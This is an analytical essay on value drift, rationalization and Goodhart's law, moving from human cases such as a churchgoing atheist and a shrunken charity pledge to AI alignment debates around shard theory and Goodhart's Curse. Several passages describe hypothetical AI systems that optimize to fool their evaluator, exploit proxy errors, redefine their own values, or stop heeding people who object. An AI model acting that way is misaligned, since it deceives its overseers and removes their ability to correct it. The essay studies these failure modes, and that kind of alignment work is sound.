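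Another reader went further and proposed that Alice has no plan at all. She imagines fragments of a possible future. Converting appeals to her very little, sitting close to Rick in church appeals to her a lot, and sitting in church while thinking it is all wrong is at least consistent with her views. The fragments that don't conflict much with any of her values combine into a future where she goes to church, so she has no purpose to hide. Turner described this as repeatedly filtering and refining a crude plan, but said it still didn't sound quite right to him, for reasons he wanted to think about more. He had also suggested, in answer to the reader who raised the shared world model, that a shard that isn't itself an agent could learn to check whether a plan would go ahead if it came up.

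The passive versions seem more plausible because they explain the same behaviour with a simpler mechanism. They also resemble Byrnes's view that people rationalize simply by searching for appealing thoughts. In principle, one could tell the accounts apart by asking Alice what she daydreams about. If her Rick shards are hiding a plan, she should rarely think of converting for Rick's sake, since that thought would reveal the plan. If they are only drawn to his approval, she should sometimes notice that the thought attracts her and feel embarrassed about it.

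### Which agent Alice resembles

Overall, Alice is closest to the ignorant agent. She judges churchgoing by her present values and overlooks how it will change them. Her plan to leave if she notices herself converting rests on the same mistake, because it assumes that a half-converted Alice will still want to leave. She isn't much like the hedonistic agent, which would convert because the converted Alice would approve of her own life. Turner's account doesn't depend on that approval.

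Alice's Rick shards, as Turner describes them, are more like a realistic agent. They foresee the change and favour it according to their current values. Theorem 16 doesn't guarantee that Alice keeps her values, because a realistic agent preserves only its own utility function and will change someone else's if that helps. If the passive accounts are right, though, no part of her is a realistic agent, and she converts only because she doesn't foresee the change and enjoys some Sundays.

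Turner's version combines Goodharting between parts with drift of the whole, but at different times. On the first Sunday, Alice's values have not yet changed. Suppose the target V is a life she can endorse as an atheist, and the proxy U is whether a plan looks harmless to her atheist values. The Rick shards find reasons that raise U without serving V, which is the adversarial kind of Goodharting. Turner claims in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* that values steer optimization and "are not optimized against", but some of Alice's values seem to be optimizing against the others.

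By the spring, the religion shard influences Alice's decisions, and the test itself has changed. Each Sunday only had to look harmless by the standards she held that week. A post on Redwood Research's blog contains a similar hypothesis about AI systems: one that starts out aligned will generally drift into misalignment after enough modifications, even if its developers select each one for alignment using fixed but unreliable measures. The post's author doesn't think this always holds. Alice may be worse off than such a system because her measure doesn't stay fixed.

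Her religion shard grew because church was rewarding, not because belief made her conduct acceptable, so her conversion is not yet a self-justifying value revision. It would become one if she felt like a fraud for singing hymns as an atheist and got rid of the feeling by deciding that she believed them. The woman who gave 2% is closer to this. Each time she tells herself that 2% is plenty, her guilt lifts, and if shard theory is right, the relief makes her more likely to think so again.

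To find out whether Alice's values were Goodharted before they drifted, a friend could have described the plan to her before the first service, saying that she was going because Rick would like her more and that she would be baptised by Easter. If she would have stayed at home, her consent depended on not seeing the plan. If she would have gone anyway, her atheism mattered less to her than she thought, and the plan didn't bypass it. The friend would have to ask before the baptism, because afterwards Alice would probably be glad the plan had worked.

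## Decide whose values the change is measured against

After her baptism, Alice would probably say that Rick had helped her find God. A year earlier, she would have said that going out with him was making her lose her good sense. She could know every fact about the change both times and still judge it differently. The case of the woman who gave 2% raises the same problem in numbers, which are easier to work with.

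### Four standards for one gift

A judge could measure her revision against at least four standards.

| Standard | Loss when she gave £800 |
|---|---|
| Her own when she promised 10% | £3,200 |
| Her own after the revision | None |
| The one she would endorse if she were calm and fully informed | Depends on what she would conclude: £1,200 if she settled on 5%, for example |
| The interests of the people she would have helped | Whatever good the other £3,200 would have done them |

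Her promise is a good reason to use the earlier standard, because people make promises to bind themselves in case they later feel differently. But a judge who always used the earlier standard would have to condemn all moral growth. Suppose a man believes charity should stay in his own town and gives £4,000 a year there. Later he comes to care about people abroad and sends them half the money. By his earlier standard he is now only half as generous, though most of us would think he had improved. The judge also has to decide how far back to go. If the woman had happily given 1% in the years before she promised 10%, £800 was twice what generosity required by her standard at that time.

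The man has improved by his later standard, but everyone who ever talked themselves into something has also improved by theirs. Judged this way, people would do better the more thoroughly they deceived themselves.

Many philosophers prefer to ask what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts and thought about them clearly. Peter Railton asks what this idealized self would want the actual person to want. By this standard, a judge can approve of the man and doubt the woman. He presumably wouldn't stop caring about people abroad if he learned more about them, but she might well give up her attachment to 2% after an afternoon with the people her £3,200 would have helped.

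Nobody can carry out this test in full, and the result may depend on the order in which she learns the facts. Suppose she would settle on 8% if she visited a clinic first, and on 3% if she went through her pension first. Then she has at least two informed selves, and a judge who picks one is rather like the child who picks which parent to ask. Information wouldn't necessarily remove her wish for an excuse, and it could also help her argue for one.

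The great advantage of using other people's interests is that she can't rewrite them. But those people would have missed out on the same £3,200 if she had lost her job in November, and nobody would then accuse her of rationalizing. They would also have gained more from £8,000, so their interests alone don't explain why a judge should measure the loss from £4,000.

A judge can reasonably use different standards for different questions. Whether she Goodharted depends on the standard she was trying to meet at the time, which was the 10% rule until she gave it up. To decide whether giving it up was a mistake, it makes more sense to ask what she would think with better information. How much harm she did depends on how her conduct affected other people's interests. Her later standard is a fair measure of what she does next year, but a poor measure of the revision, because the revision produced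 it.

### Sour grapes

The philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster suggested judging such a change by how it came about. His *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox changes its opinion of the grapes, but Elster was mainly interested in people who stop wanting what they can't have. He called the results adaptive preferences. People form them without noticing, because it is less frustrating to stop wanting something than to keep wanting it when it is out of reach.

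Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately try to change their desires, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Both can leave people with the same desires, but Elster thought that people who adapt without noticing tend to belittle what they can't have, while people who plan their characters tend to learn to appreciate what they can have. He used the distinction against utilitarians. If poor people have stopped wanting a better life, a government that only tries to satisfy people's wants will conclude that they need very little.

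The woman could afford the £4,000 gift in June, but by December she had spent the money. If she simply noticed one evening that 2% seemed like plenty, her preference was adaptive. If she had instead decided in June that she preferred a modest rule she could keep to an ambitious one she would break, that would have been character planning, and she could have discussed it openly with a friend.

Critics object that how a preference forms doesn't settle whether it is good. Martha Nussbaum pointed out in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that children may want to fly like birds and later drop the wish without planning to, and are probably better off for it. Deliberate planning can also go badly. The weekend course on living without guilt would be character planning, but the woman would still come home with a way to give less and feel fine about it. Elster's distinction gives a judge a reason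 to look again at her 2% rule, because she never considered it before she had it. But the judge still needs one of the four standards to say whether it is worse than the 10% rule.

### When someone comes to value the measure

The fox changes its mind without any help, whereas in value capture someone else supplies the new value. Nguyen (2024) gives three conditions for value capture in *Value capture*. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. They enter a setting, often an institution, that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of one of these values. This version then comes to dominate their reasoning, without their having adapted it to themselves. In a more recent interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says the simplified version "takes over".

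Nguyen's first example is a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen guesses they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. He told Science Friday that something similar had happened to him with dieting, rock climbing and philosophy. At first he could mostly ignore the scores and think about the interesting questions, or about feeling better in his body, but over time he came to care about the scores themselves.

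People can use a metric without being captured by it. In *Value capture*, Nguyen describes someone who aims for a daily step count but checks every few months whether they feel healthier, and changes the goal if they don't. He also distinguishes two kinds of capture. In wholesale capture, people replace the value itself, as when someone enters a career for joy and ends up caring only about money. In application capture, people still describe their values as before but use the metric to apply them. For example, an academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and wisdom, yet judge each of her articles by its citation count.

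Nguyen gives two reasons why value capture is bad. First, it changes the goal of an activity in a way that can spoil the activity. Someone who joined Twitter to understand and connect with people, and now wants likes, will probably have worse conversations. Second, working out exactly what we value is part of governing ourselves, and captured people outsource this work. They take their values "off the rack" and stop adjusting them in light of their own experience.

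Nguyen's article mostly defends a practical version of the second reason, which is that values fit us better when we have adjusted them ourselves. Institutions need measures that strangers can apply in the same way everywhere. People in England once measured land in hides, a hide being enough land to support an average family. Judging the size of a hide in a given valley took local knowledge, so distant officials were better off with acres, which measure area regardless of fertility. But a family can't judge from acreage alone whether its land will feed them. Nguyen is undecided on whether losing control of one's values is also bad in itself, partly because we all get many of our values from other people.

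Ordinary Goodharting leaves a person, like the man who avoids his bathroom scale, with something to regret. If John and Shelley now care about steps for their own sake, they got what they wanted from their holiday and failed only by the values they had before they bought the Fitbits. The academic is closer to Goodharting because she still professes her old value. If a colleague shows her that her most cited article is wrong, then by her own account of what she cares about, she ought to mind.

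The woman who gave 2% doesn't fit Nguyen's definition, since she took her new value from her own conduct. If anything, the 10% rule fits it better, because it is a round number that many people adopt unchanged from a church or a campaign. She might therefore claim that she was only adapting the rule to her own life.

Nguyen once made a change that looks rather similar. When he took up climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable at his lack of progress. He flourished once he aim instead to find elegant climbs and do them as delicately as he could. Nobody else had a stake in how hard his climbs were, so his enjoyment was good evidence that the new aim suited him, though an unsympathetic friend might have called it an excuse. When a value concerns what we owe to other people, feeling better under a new rule is much weaker evidence, because we would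 also feel better if the rule were only an excuse. Nguyen also accepts that large collective efforts such as vaccination need clear, shared targets. Giving may be another case where a shared figure works better than one tailored to each person.

### Whether there is a true target at all

We have assumed so far that the woman has definite values at any given time, even if they change. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI systems that learn what people value, doubts that anyone does. In a series of posts called *Reducing Goodhart*, he starts from the usual account of Goodhart's law, in which we compare a proxy U with a person's true values V. He argues that a person is a physical system, that an observer has to make choices to say what it wants, and that different reasonable choices lead to different values. The observer has to decide what counts as part of the person, what to do when the person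 says different things at different times, and how to extend their preferences to situations they have never faced.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behaviour fits many sets of values. Steiner goes further and thinks that even the exact state of someone's brain would fit several acceptable accounts of what they want. In the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he calls the usual picture Absolute Goodhart, since it measures everything against one fixed set of values. He proposes replacing it with Relative Goodhart, in which we "can only compare inferred values to other inferred values".

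This makes no difference in easy cases. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring, the dolphins may learn to tear the litter into smaller pieces. That is a failure by any sensible account of what the trainers want. The accounts disagree in stranger cases, and Steiner lists things that can still go wrong in those cases even if there are no true values. An AI system might interpret people in a way they would object to, settle conflicts between different accounts of their values in a way they dislike, or push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to attribute preferences to people.

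The first two items on this list depend on what Steiner calls meta-preferences, which include people's preferences about how others should work out what they want. If the woman had said in June, "If I start telling you in December that 2% is enough, don't believe me," her own instructions would give her June values authority over her December ones. If she had said that she expected to learn a lot by December and would trust her later self, the judge should give more weight to the revision. She could also revise her meta-preferences in December. Steiner accepts that his approach is circular in this way, and the circularity would be hard to avoid, but because of it a judge should prefer instructions she gave before she needed an excuse.

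One reader objected that Steiner had shown only that true values are hard to find, not that they don't exist. The same reader thought that assuming a true V makes the case for Goodhart's law stronger, because if proxies fail even when there is a definite target, we can hardly expect them to do better without one. Steiner answered that he was mainly attacking the habit of assuming that people have a utility function and then scoring an AI system against it. For him, the big question was how to talk about misalignment without such a standard. He later wrote that he still endorsed the series, and repeated that extracting a person's values always depends on choices by whoever does it. Another reader agreed with him and compared research on human values to a soft science, in which careful people don't trust a model outside the range where they have tested it.

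A judge who can't find the woman's true values has to compare candidates whether or not the true values exist. But doubt that they exist weakens the argument that she Goodharted because 10% was only ever a rule of thumb for a deeper aim, which she still has. If Steiner is right, people who make this argument have to show that a reasonable account of her includes the deeper aim, rather than assume it.

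### Drawing the bullseye afterwards

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong grants that there is a true V and asks why we expect the pursuit of U to harm it. Maximizing U will almost never raise V as much as maximizing V would, which is nearly true by definition. It is a further claim that V will eventually fall, and for some targets the reverse happens. To see this, suppose that V equals U in all ordinary circumstances and falls behind when someone pushes U too far. Then define another possible target,

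V′ = 2U − V.

The table gives an example in which V equals U until U passes 10.

| U | V | V′ = 2U − V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 25 |
| 30 | 5 | 55 |

As U goes from 20 to 30, V falls by 10 and V′ rises by 30. Anyone who had only seen values of U up to 10 couldn't tell V from V′, so they couldn't predict whether pushing U further would do harm or good. Armstrong concludes that when we expect Goodhart's law to do damage, we are relying on something we know about human values in particular. In his more natural example of the reverse problem, someone who cares about total welfare but uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy may find that total welfare rises faster than the proxy.

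Several readers thought the puzzle was a trick. If V is human flourishing and U is a country's gross domestic product, then V′ is twice the gross domestic product minus human flourishing, which nobody has ever wanted. Armstrong replied that V′ is almost as easy to define as V, because its definition uses only V and the simple quantity U. Others answered that V′ goes up with U because U is part of its definition. Someone who started with V′ as their goal would have had to be very lucky to choose U as a proxy for it. One reader compared this to target shooting, where "you don't get the luxury of drawing your bullseye after you shoot".

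The woman built her new standard from the gift she wants to excuse, just as V′ is defined in terms of U. This dependence is a useful warning sign for a judge who isn't sure the woman has any true values. If the woman can't explain her standard without mentioning what she did, she probably made it to fit her conduct.

### How much agreement a loss requires

If there are several candidates for a person's true values, we need to know how far they must agree before we can call a change a loss. Neth answers this question for proxy failure, using a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which true utility can depend on every feature of the world but the proxy depends on only some of them. Because resources are limited, maximizing the proxy means taking resources from every neglected feature until it reaches its lowest possible level. For example, an academic department that maximizes publications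 may flood journals with variations on the same paper because nobody is counting originality.

Whether this is bad depends on true utility. Neth compares three conditions, which differ in how much they require the candidates for true utility to agree.

| Condition | What has to be true | What the candidates must agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | For any level of true utility, the affordable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set | Everything except the zero point and the size of the units |
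| Actual Balance | Some neglected feature is above its lowest level now, and every feasible state where it is at its lowest is worse than the present | How states rank |
| Minimal Balance | In every feasible state that is best by true utility, some neglected feature is above its lowest level | Which states are best |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on Compactness, which roughly means that one can't keep trading one feature for another without true utility eventually falling below any given level. Neth finds this condition too weak in one way, because it guarantees harm only if neglected features can fall low enough. He also finds it too strong, because it excludes any true utility function with a lower bound.

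He prefers the other two. Given Minimal Balance, anyone who maximizes the proxy will miss the best possible result. Given Actual Balance, they will eventually end up worse off than when they started. Actual Balance requires only a ranking, not numbers for how good each thing is, and the ranking can have gaps.

Measuring the size of a loss requires more agreement. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the best feasible result is about 6.64, about 2.4 more than maximizing happiness alone gives. He calls this difference the ideal proxy loss. He measures the actual proxy loss from the starting point instead, so it is negative whenever pursuing the proxy leaves someone better off than before. These sizes are meaningful only if the candidates agree on everything but their units.

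A loss therefore doesn't require a unique V. Suppose several people try to describe what John and Shelley valued before they bought their Fitbits, and all rank a holiday at the opera with friends above one spent walking in circles. They can agree that the couple lost out by those values, even if they disagree about how much. Neth thinks proxy failure explains why value capture is often bad. He can say this because true utility stays fixed in his model while the person's reasoning changes, so he isn't measuring captured people by their present values.

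The woman's two standards differ too much for this to settle her case, since they even rank different gifts as best. Still, neither ranks £800 above £4,000, so the larger gift would have been safe under both. A judge should be careful with this argument, because neither standard takes account of her rent, and by the same reasoning she should have given away her whole salary.

Neth also thinks it is often reasonable for sceptics to demand a harder test of intelligence after an AI system passes one, although people accuse them of moving the goalposts. He thinks so because the test was only a proxy, and the sceptics have noticed that a system can pass it without general intelligence. The woman could say that 10% was only a proxy too, but she made her standard easier to meet after failing it, whereas the sceptics make theirs harder after a success they distrust.

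### Whether the excuse could be wiser than the rule

A proxy can also be too demanding, and people sometimes reveal this by how they act before they can explain it. Cushman bases his defence of rationalization on cases like these, in which instincts, norms and habits carry information that reasoning lacks. He calls the beliefs and desires we concoct after the fact a "useful fiction", because we didn't have them when we acted but tend to reason better once we adopt them.

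Some fictions are better than others. Someone who recoils from a snake might conclude that snakes bite, or that they shoot crossbows, and either belief would explain the recoil. Cushman thinks people choose between such explanations in a way that approximates Bayes' rule:

P(belief | act) ∝ P(act | belief) × P(belief).

Both beliefs make recoiling likely, but the one about crossbows was very improbable to begin with.

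The woman might learn something from her £800 in the same way. Perhaps she chose 10% because it was a round number, and was reluctant to give that much because her parents ran out of money every month when she was a child. If so, 2% could be a better rule for her than 10%, even though she arrived at it by making excuses.

In commentaries published with Cushman's article, some critics doubted his evidence. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer looked at an experiment in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another that they had rated the same. The participants' ratings of the supposed choice rose by an average of 0.08 points on a six-point scale. Cushman also uses the example of women in Fiji who avoid certain seafood during pregnancy simply because it is the custom, and who could come to believe, correctly, that the seafood is dangerous by rationalizing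 their behavior. According to Dahl and Waltzer, most of the women told interviewers they already believed this. Stafford makes a similar complaint in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*.

Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach doubted that people need to rationalize their habits. If you switch on the light out of habit in a room where a baby is sleeping, you say that you forgot about the baby, not that you must have wanted the room bright. The woman could likewise say that she spent the money and is sorry.

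Other critics accepted that people rationalize a great deal but thought they do it for another reason. Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that rationalizing protects our belief that we are good, competent and stable, which keeps us motivated. He cites a study in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. Eating beef gives no information about cows' feelings, so it is hard to see what these people could have learned from their behaviour. Cushman may still be right about instincts such as the fear of heights. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) takes roughly this position, holding that rationalization can be adaptive in some domains but probably isn't in many important ones.

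Even where Cushman is right, he measures usefulness by biological fitness, a fifth standard that few people would choose for judging their own generosity. A reluctance to part with one's resources may have served our ancestors well without having anything to do with what we owe strangers. Jesse Graham made a related point about groups in his commentary on Cushman. Believing in its own moral superiority can make a nation more united, and Americans once used the doctrine of manifest destiny to excuse slavery and the killing of Native Americans.

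Jason D'Cruz proposed distinguishing between rationalizations that extract information from instincts, norms and habits and those that begin with wishful thinking. To tell which kind the woman's is, a friend could show her that she can easily afford £4,000. Ellis and Schwitzgebel observe in their commentary that people who are rationalizing tend to answer a refuted reason with a new one. Her worry about money was probably genuine if she then drops the 2% rule, but probably not if she finds another argument for 2%. Had she held back because an earlier gift left her short of rent, she could have learned something from her reluctance about what she can afford. If she only wanted a better holiday, the £800 is evidence only that she likes holidays.

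## What the human case can and cannot show about AI values

Alex Turner and some other researchers think the way people care about their relatives is evidence against the fear that an AI system with slightly wrong values would be a disaster. To judge whether they are right, we need to ask how anyone knows that human caring lasts, because people who had revised their values to fit their conduct would also think their caring had lasted.

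### Goodhart's Curse and Turner's brother

Turner's opponent is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Goodhart's Curse". *Goodhart's Curse*, a reference page on the AI alignment site Arbital, describes it as a combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. The optimizer's curse is that people who estimate the value of many options and pick the one with the highest estimate tend to pick one they have overrated.

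Turner illustrates this with a raffle winner choosing a prize. One prize is a book worth 10, and the winner's estimate of its value has a standard deviation of 1. The others are widgets worth 1 each, and the winner's estimates of their values have a standard deviation of 4. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a single widget has about a 1.5% chance of looking better than the book. With 100 widgets, the chance that at least one looks better than the book is about 68%.

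Suppose people try to give an AI their values, V, but it ends up pursuing U instead. Even if U matches V on average, a search for the highest U will favour options where U overstates V. This happens even if the AI wishes no one harm. A more powerful AI considers more options and so finds more of these errors, which is why Yudkowsky expects small mistakes in U to do enormous damage.

In August 2022 Turner wrote an imaginary dialogue with Yudkowsky about this. His argument goes roughly as follows:

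1. If Goodhart's Curse holds in general, then anyone who cares about another person imperfectly, and becomes good enough at getting what they want, will bring about a future that the other person deeply regrets.
2. Turner's care for his brother is imperfect.
3. Turner can imagine himself becoming much older and smarter, and he foresees that he would not bring about such a future for his brother.
4. So either Goodhart's Curse doesn't hold in general, or something exempts humans from it.

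Turner thinks the argument also works the other way round. He expects that if his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would still contain a lot of what Turner values, though it might be bad for other reasons. If one rejects the second premise and says that brothers care about each other perfectly, then evolution produced perfect caring without anyone designing it, which would suggest that the task is easier than Yudkowsky thinks.

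The Yudkowsky character in the dialogue replies that evolution selected people to look after their kin. Turner says this explains how the mechanism arose but not how it works, like explaining a car's speed by saying it just came back from the garage. The Yudkowsky character also suggests that people don't search hard enough to run into the worst errors. Turner grants that if he rated a vast number of plans for improving himself and took the top one, it might well be terrible. But he says he wouldn't choose that way, because he already knows this.

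Turner has since added a warning that he finds the essay's presentation somewhat confused. He also concedes that biological humans may find it hard to become more intelligent while keeping their values, though he thinks his main point still holds. His conclusion is more modest than it may sound because, according to Arbital, nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the Curse applies. For instance, if U and V tend to rise together and jointly follow a bell curve (a multivariate normal distribution), choosing the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. So even defenders of the Curse need to explain which kinds of imperfect caring it affects.

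### Wanting to work hard or wanting a good mark

Turner's own explanation is that people use their values to guide their search for plans, rather than searching for whatever plan would make those values respond most strongly. He asks us to imagine a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She can make him want either to work hard or to do whatever she would judge to be hard work.

The first boy, whom Turner calls evaluation-child, has a reason to look for ways to fool his mother. He will prefer any plan he can think of that would impress her without involving work. Turner calls this grader-optimization, because the boy's aim is a high grade from whoever evaluates him. The second boy, value-child, has no such reason. Before school he walks away from friends who are talking about the video game Fortnite, because he predicts that he would otherwise daydream about it in maths. He avoids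 anything that might trick him into working less, including his own tempting thoughts.

Turner adds that value-child's values don't have to be perfect. Someone who likes candy has thousands of small learned influences on their decisions, such as salivating at the word "candy" when hungry. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still like candy.

The woman who gave 2% resembles both boys. She wanted charities to have the money, but by December she also wanted to judge herself generous, and she found a way to do so that left the charities with £800. Turner says people have shards that favour happiness, not shards that favour a high reading from whatever part of them evaluates happiness. But wanting a clear conscience is very close to wanting a good evaluation. Batson's participants, who flipped a coin and took the better task anyway, seem to have wanted a clear conscience too.

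Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent proposes changes to its plan, keeps any that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and stops when it can't find another improvement. One reader asked why this wasn't grader-optimization, since the program chooses plans by how well they score. Turner answered that the difference lies in which plans the agent generates. An agent rewarded in training for making diamonds will generate plans for making them, while one rewarded for impressing a diamond evaluator will generate plans for studying the evaluator. He admitted that none of his attempts to define the distinction was sufficient.

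The same reader asked how anyone would produce value-child. A mother might instead get an "almost-value-child", who values difficult work and takes harder and harder courses while their marks get worse.

Another reader thought Turner had only hidden the conflict. An AI that values diamonds will avoid fooling itself about diamonds as it understands them. If its programmer understands diamonds differently, the AI may find a way to make them that it considers brilliant but the programmer considers a loophole. The AI itself decides which inputs count as adversarial. After talking to this reader, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. In the essay the reader was commenting on, he also answers someone else who had made a similar point. He suggests that if he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for ways to exploit the difference.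 The comparison works for coffee because both of them can have what they want, but it helps less if the AI's plan uses up what the programmer needed.

The objection also applies to self-justifying revision, because an agent uses the standard it holds at the time to guard against deception. Once the woman has accepted the argument for 2%, she no longer thinks it fooled her.

### Turning habits into a goal

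A third reader argued that people become less dependent on their shards as they become more reflective. Suppose value-child goes to live with his grandmother on a tropical island during a pandemic. He can put off his recorded lectures indefinitely, and she keeps baking him cakes. His habits of hard work formed in a classroom, so they help him little here. But he can notice that he has generally worked hard, conclude that he values hard work, and adopt it as an explicit goal. He can then plan for distractions he has never faced.

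The reader expected Goodharting to begin here, because an agent can maximize an explicit goal. A kind person might have separate inclinations not to kill, to cheer people up and to be a good friend. If they summed these up as utilitarianism and discarded the rest, they might do terrible things with good intentions. An AI might similarly decide that its concern for humans had really been concern for something more abstract that didn't require humans.

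A defender of shard theory replied that few children with those inclinations grow up to abandon them, and that even philosophically minded adults mostly adopt utilitarianism "as attire" and keep making decisions as before. The critic answered that these adults don't take their conclusions seriously, but that a superintelligence would.

Neither of them had figures, and the woman's case suggests a further problem. To sum up her values, she has to decide which of her past acts express them and which were lapses. If she does this in December, she may well decide that the £800 expresses her values and that the June promise was a lapse into enthusiasm. An agent could therefore change its standard while trying to describe it, even if it never maximized anything.

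### Four kinds of evidence that someone still cares

Value revision threatens Turner's third premise. Suppose a man has become immensely capable, and we want to know whether he still cares about his brother. We could have four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it is worth if he may have revised his standard |
|---|---|
| He is satisfied with how he has treated his brother | Little or nothing, since he might be satisfied either way |
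| He predicted beforehand that he would treat his brother well | Less than before, since he may not have foreseen the revision |
| His brother is satisfied | As much as before, unless he has influenced his brother's judgement |
| He has kept a commitment that he recorded beforehand | As much as before, unless he can reinterpret the wording |

Some invented numbers illustrate how large the differences could be. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that his care has survived. If it has, he has a 95% chance of being satisfied with his conduct. If it hasn't, but he always revises his standard to match his conduct, he also has a 95% chance of being satisfied. Learning that he is satisfied then leaves our estimate at 50%. If revision leaves him satisfied only half the time, our estimate rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or about 66%. Now suppose his brother has a 90% chance of being satisfied if the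 care has survived and a 20% chance if it hasn't. Learning that the brother is satisfied raises our estimate from 50% to about 82%.

In another exchange about shard theory, a critic gave a historical example of the first kind of evidence. Before contraception, people seem to have valued having children and enjoying sex as a bundle. Many people now enjoy sex without having children and think they have kept their true values, although a survey taken before contraception would have given mixed results. The critic suspected that we often decide afterwards which of our values were the true ones. A defender of shard theory answered that the two desires probably had separate origins in past rewards. Even if they did, our approval of the change doesn't show whether those earlier people would have approved, just as Alice's approval of her conversion doesn't show whether she would have approved beforehand.

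### How well people foresee their own changes

Turner relies mainly on the second kind of evidence. He says he has reasonably accurate access to how he would act, because he can imagine himself in the situation. Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with him, is warier of introspection. On the podcast AXRP, Pope said that it gives some evidence but that we shouldn't take its results literally. He compared it to asking ChatGPT how it thinks, which often produces wrong answers that can still help someone work out how it does think.

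The defender of shard theory offered the same critic a more careful thought experiment, in which you can choose from pills that would give you any values you liked, and you understand what each would do. You presumably wouldn't choose one that made your values almost completely unlike your old ones, as Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents would lead us to expect. But nobody offered the woman a pill labelled "2%". She came to her new rule through excuses, and she might have refused a pill that would have given her the same rule.

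Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. They then compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds, since both concern the same decade of life.

In the most relevant study, 2,717 adults rated the current importance to them of ten basic values, such as success, security and hedonism. They then rated the same values either as they would have rated them ten years earlier or as they expected to rate them in ten years. At every age, people predicted less change than people a decade older reported. The gap shrank with age but persisted among people over 50. It was larger for values than for personality or for preferences such as a favourite type of music.

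Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues had relied on people's memories instead of measuring actual change. They had a partial answer from a separate survey, which had tested the personalities of 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.52, where a higher figure means less change. In Quoidbach and colleagues' own sample, present personality agreed with remembered personality at 0.51 and with predicted personality at 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember roughly the right amount of change and to predict too little.

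This comparison is weaker than it looks. The two samples took different personality tests, and people who take a test twice will score somewhat differently even if they haven't changed, as Chen and Risen's students did when they ranked prints twice. The comparison also covers only personality. For values, the researchers could compare the predictions only with people's memories, and someone who has revised their standards may misremember the old ones.

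Other critics thought the effect was partly a statistical mistake. Suppose I score 50 for extraversion and think I am equally likely to score 35 or 65 in ten years. If researchers ask for my best prediction, I should say 50, and they will record that I expect no change, even though I am certain I will change by 15 points. Some of these critics reanalysed the data where they could and found that the illusion largely disappeared. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection and asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would. They still found a gap. That question avoids the problem, but it is so general that the answers are also more likely to reflect vague impressions.

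A later dispute concerned the same point. In 2019 Harris and Busseri compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction with what they reported about ten years later, and concluded that most people were accurate or expected too much change. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) reanalysed the data and concluded that people expect too little. Across 3,909 people, actual changes, up or down, were on average 0.15 points larger than predicted ones. Quoidbach and colleagues were right that an average can stay nearly the same while individuals change. But they measured predicted change as the distance between someone's present score and their best guess, so the person who might score 35 or 65 would seem to expect no change if their best guess matched their present score. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied that the results differed because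 one analysis counted the direction of change and the other only its size.

People probably underestimate how much they will change, though it is unclear by how much. Even a large underestimate wouldn't refute Turner, because someone can come to care more about security and less about success without loving their brother any less. None of these studies examined how people would treat anyone in particular. They give us reason to trust his forecast less, especially over the very long life he imagines, but not to expect the opposite.

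### What revision leaves standing

Turner's brother has his own wishes, and Turner can't change them by revising his view of what brothers owe each other. If Turner began neglecting his brother and decided that brothers need their independence, his brother could still say that he was lonely. This gives Turner's argument an advantage over the woman's defence of her 2% rule.

The brother's verdict is only useful while he can form it independently. A much more capable person could persuade him, make him dependent, or leave him so few choices that he stopped wanting more, like the people with adaptive preferences whom Elster described. In a starker example from Arbital, an AI tries to satisfy human values, which its designers have defined in terms of human brains. While it is unsure what brains want, it treats people's objections as evidence. Later it scans a brain, concludes that brains want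 heroin most, and no longer learns anything from people shouting "stop". Treating a standard as an estimate, as Everitt and colleagues suggest, therefore protects the people affected only while their objections can change the estimate.

Commitments recorded beforehand have a different weakness, because they can only show whether someone kept to their old standard. They show this most clearly when they are exact. "I will never sell the house he lives in" is much harder to reinterpret than "I will be a good brother", and anyone with the woman's bank statements could see that she had broken her promise of £4,000 by the end of December. But the man who began giving to people abroad broke a rule about local charity, and we thought better of him for it. It therefore helps to have both kinds of evidence. Someone who breaks a promise has probably learned something if the person it was meant to protect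 is glad.

Turner could rebuild his third premise on what people's siblings say about them. Many people have become far more capable than they were as children, and their siblings would still say, without prompting, that these people have treated them well. Estranged siblings and families who fight over inheritances would have to count as evidence against the premise. This version doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own conduct, so self-justification can't explain the favorable reports. However, growing up is a much smaller change than becoming superintelligent, and most siblings who behave badly must answer to friends, courts and other relatives.

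### Why drift might not be a disaster

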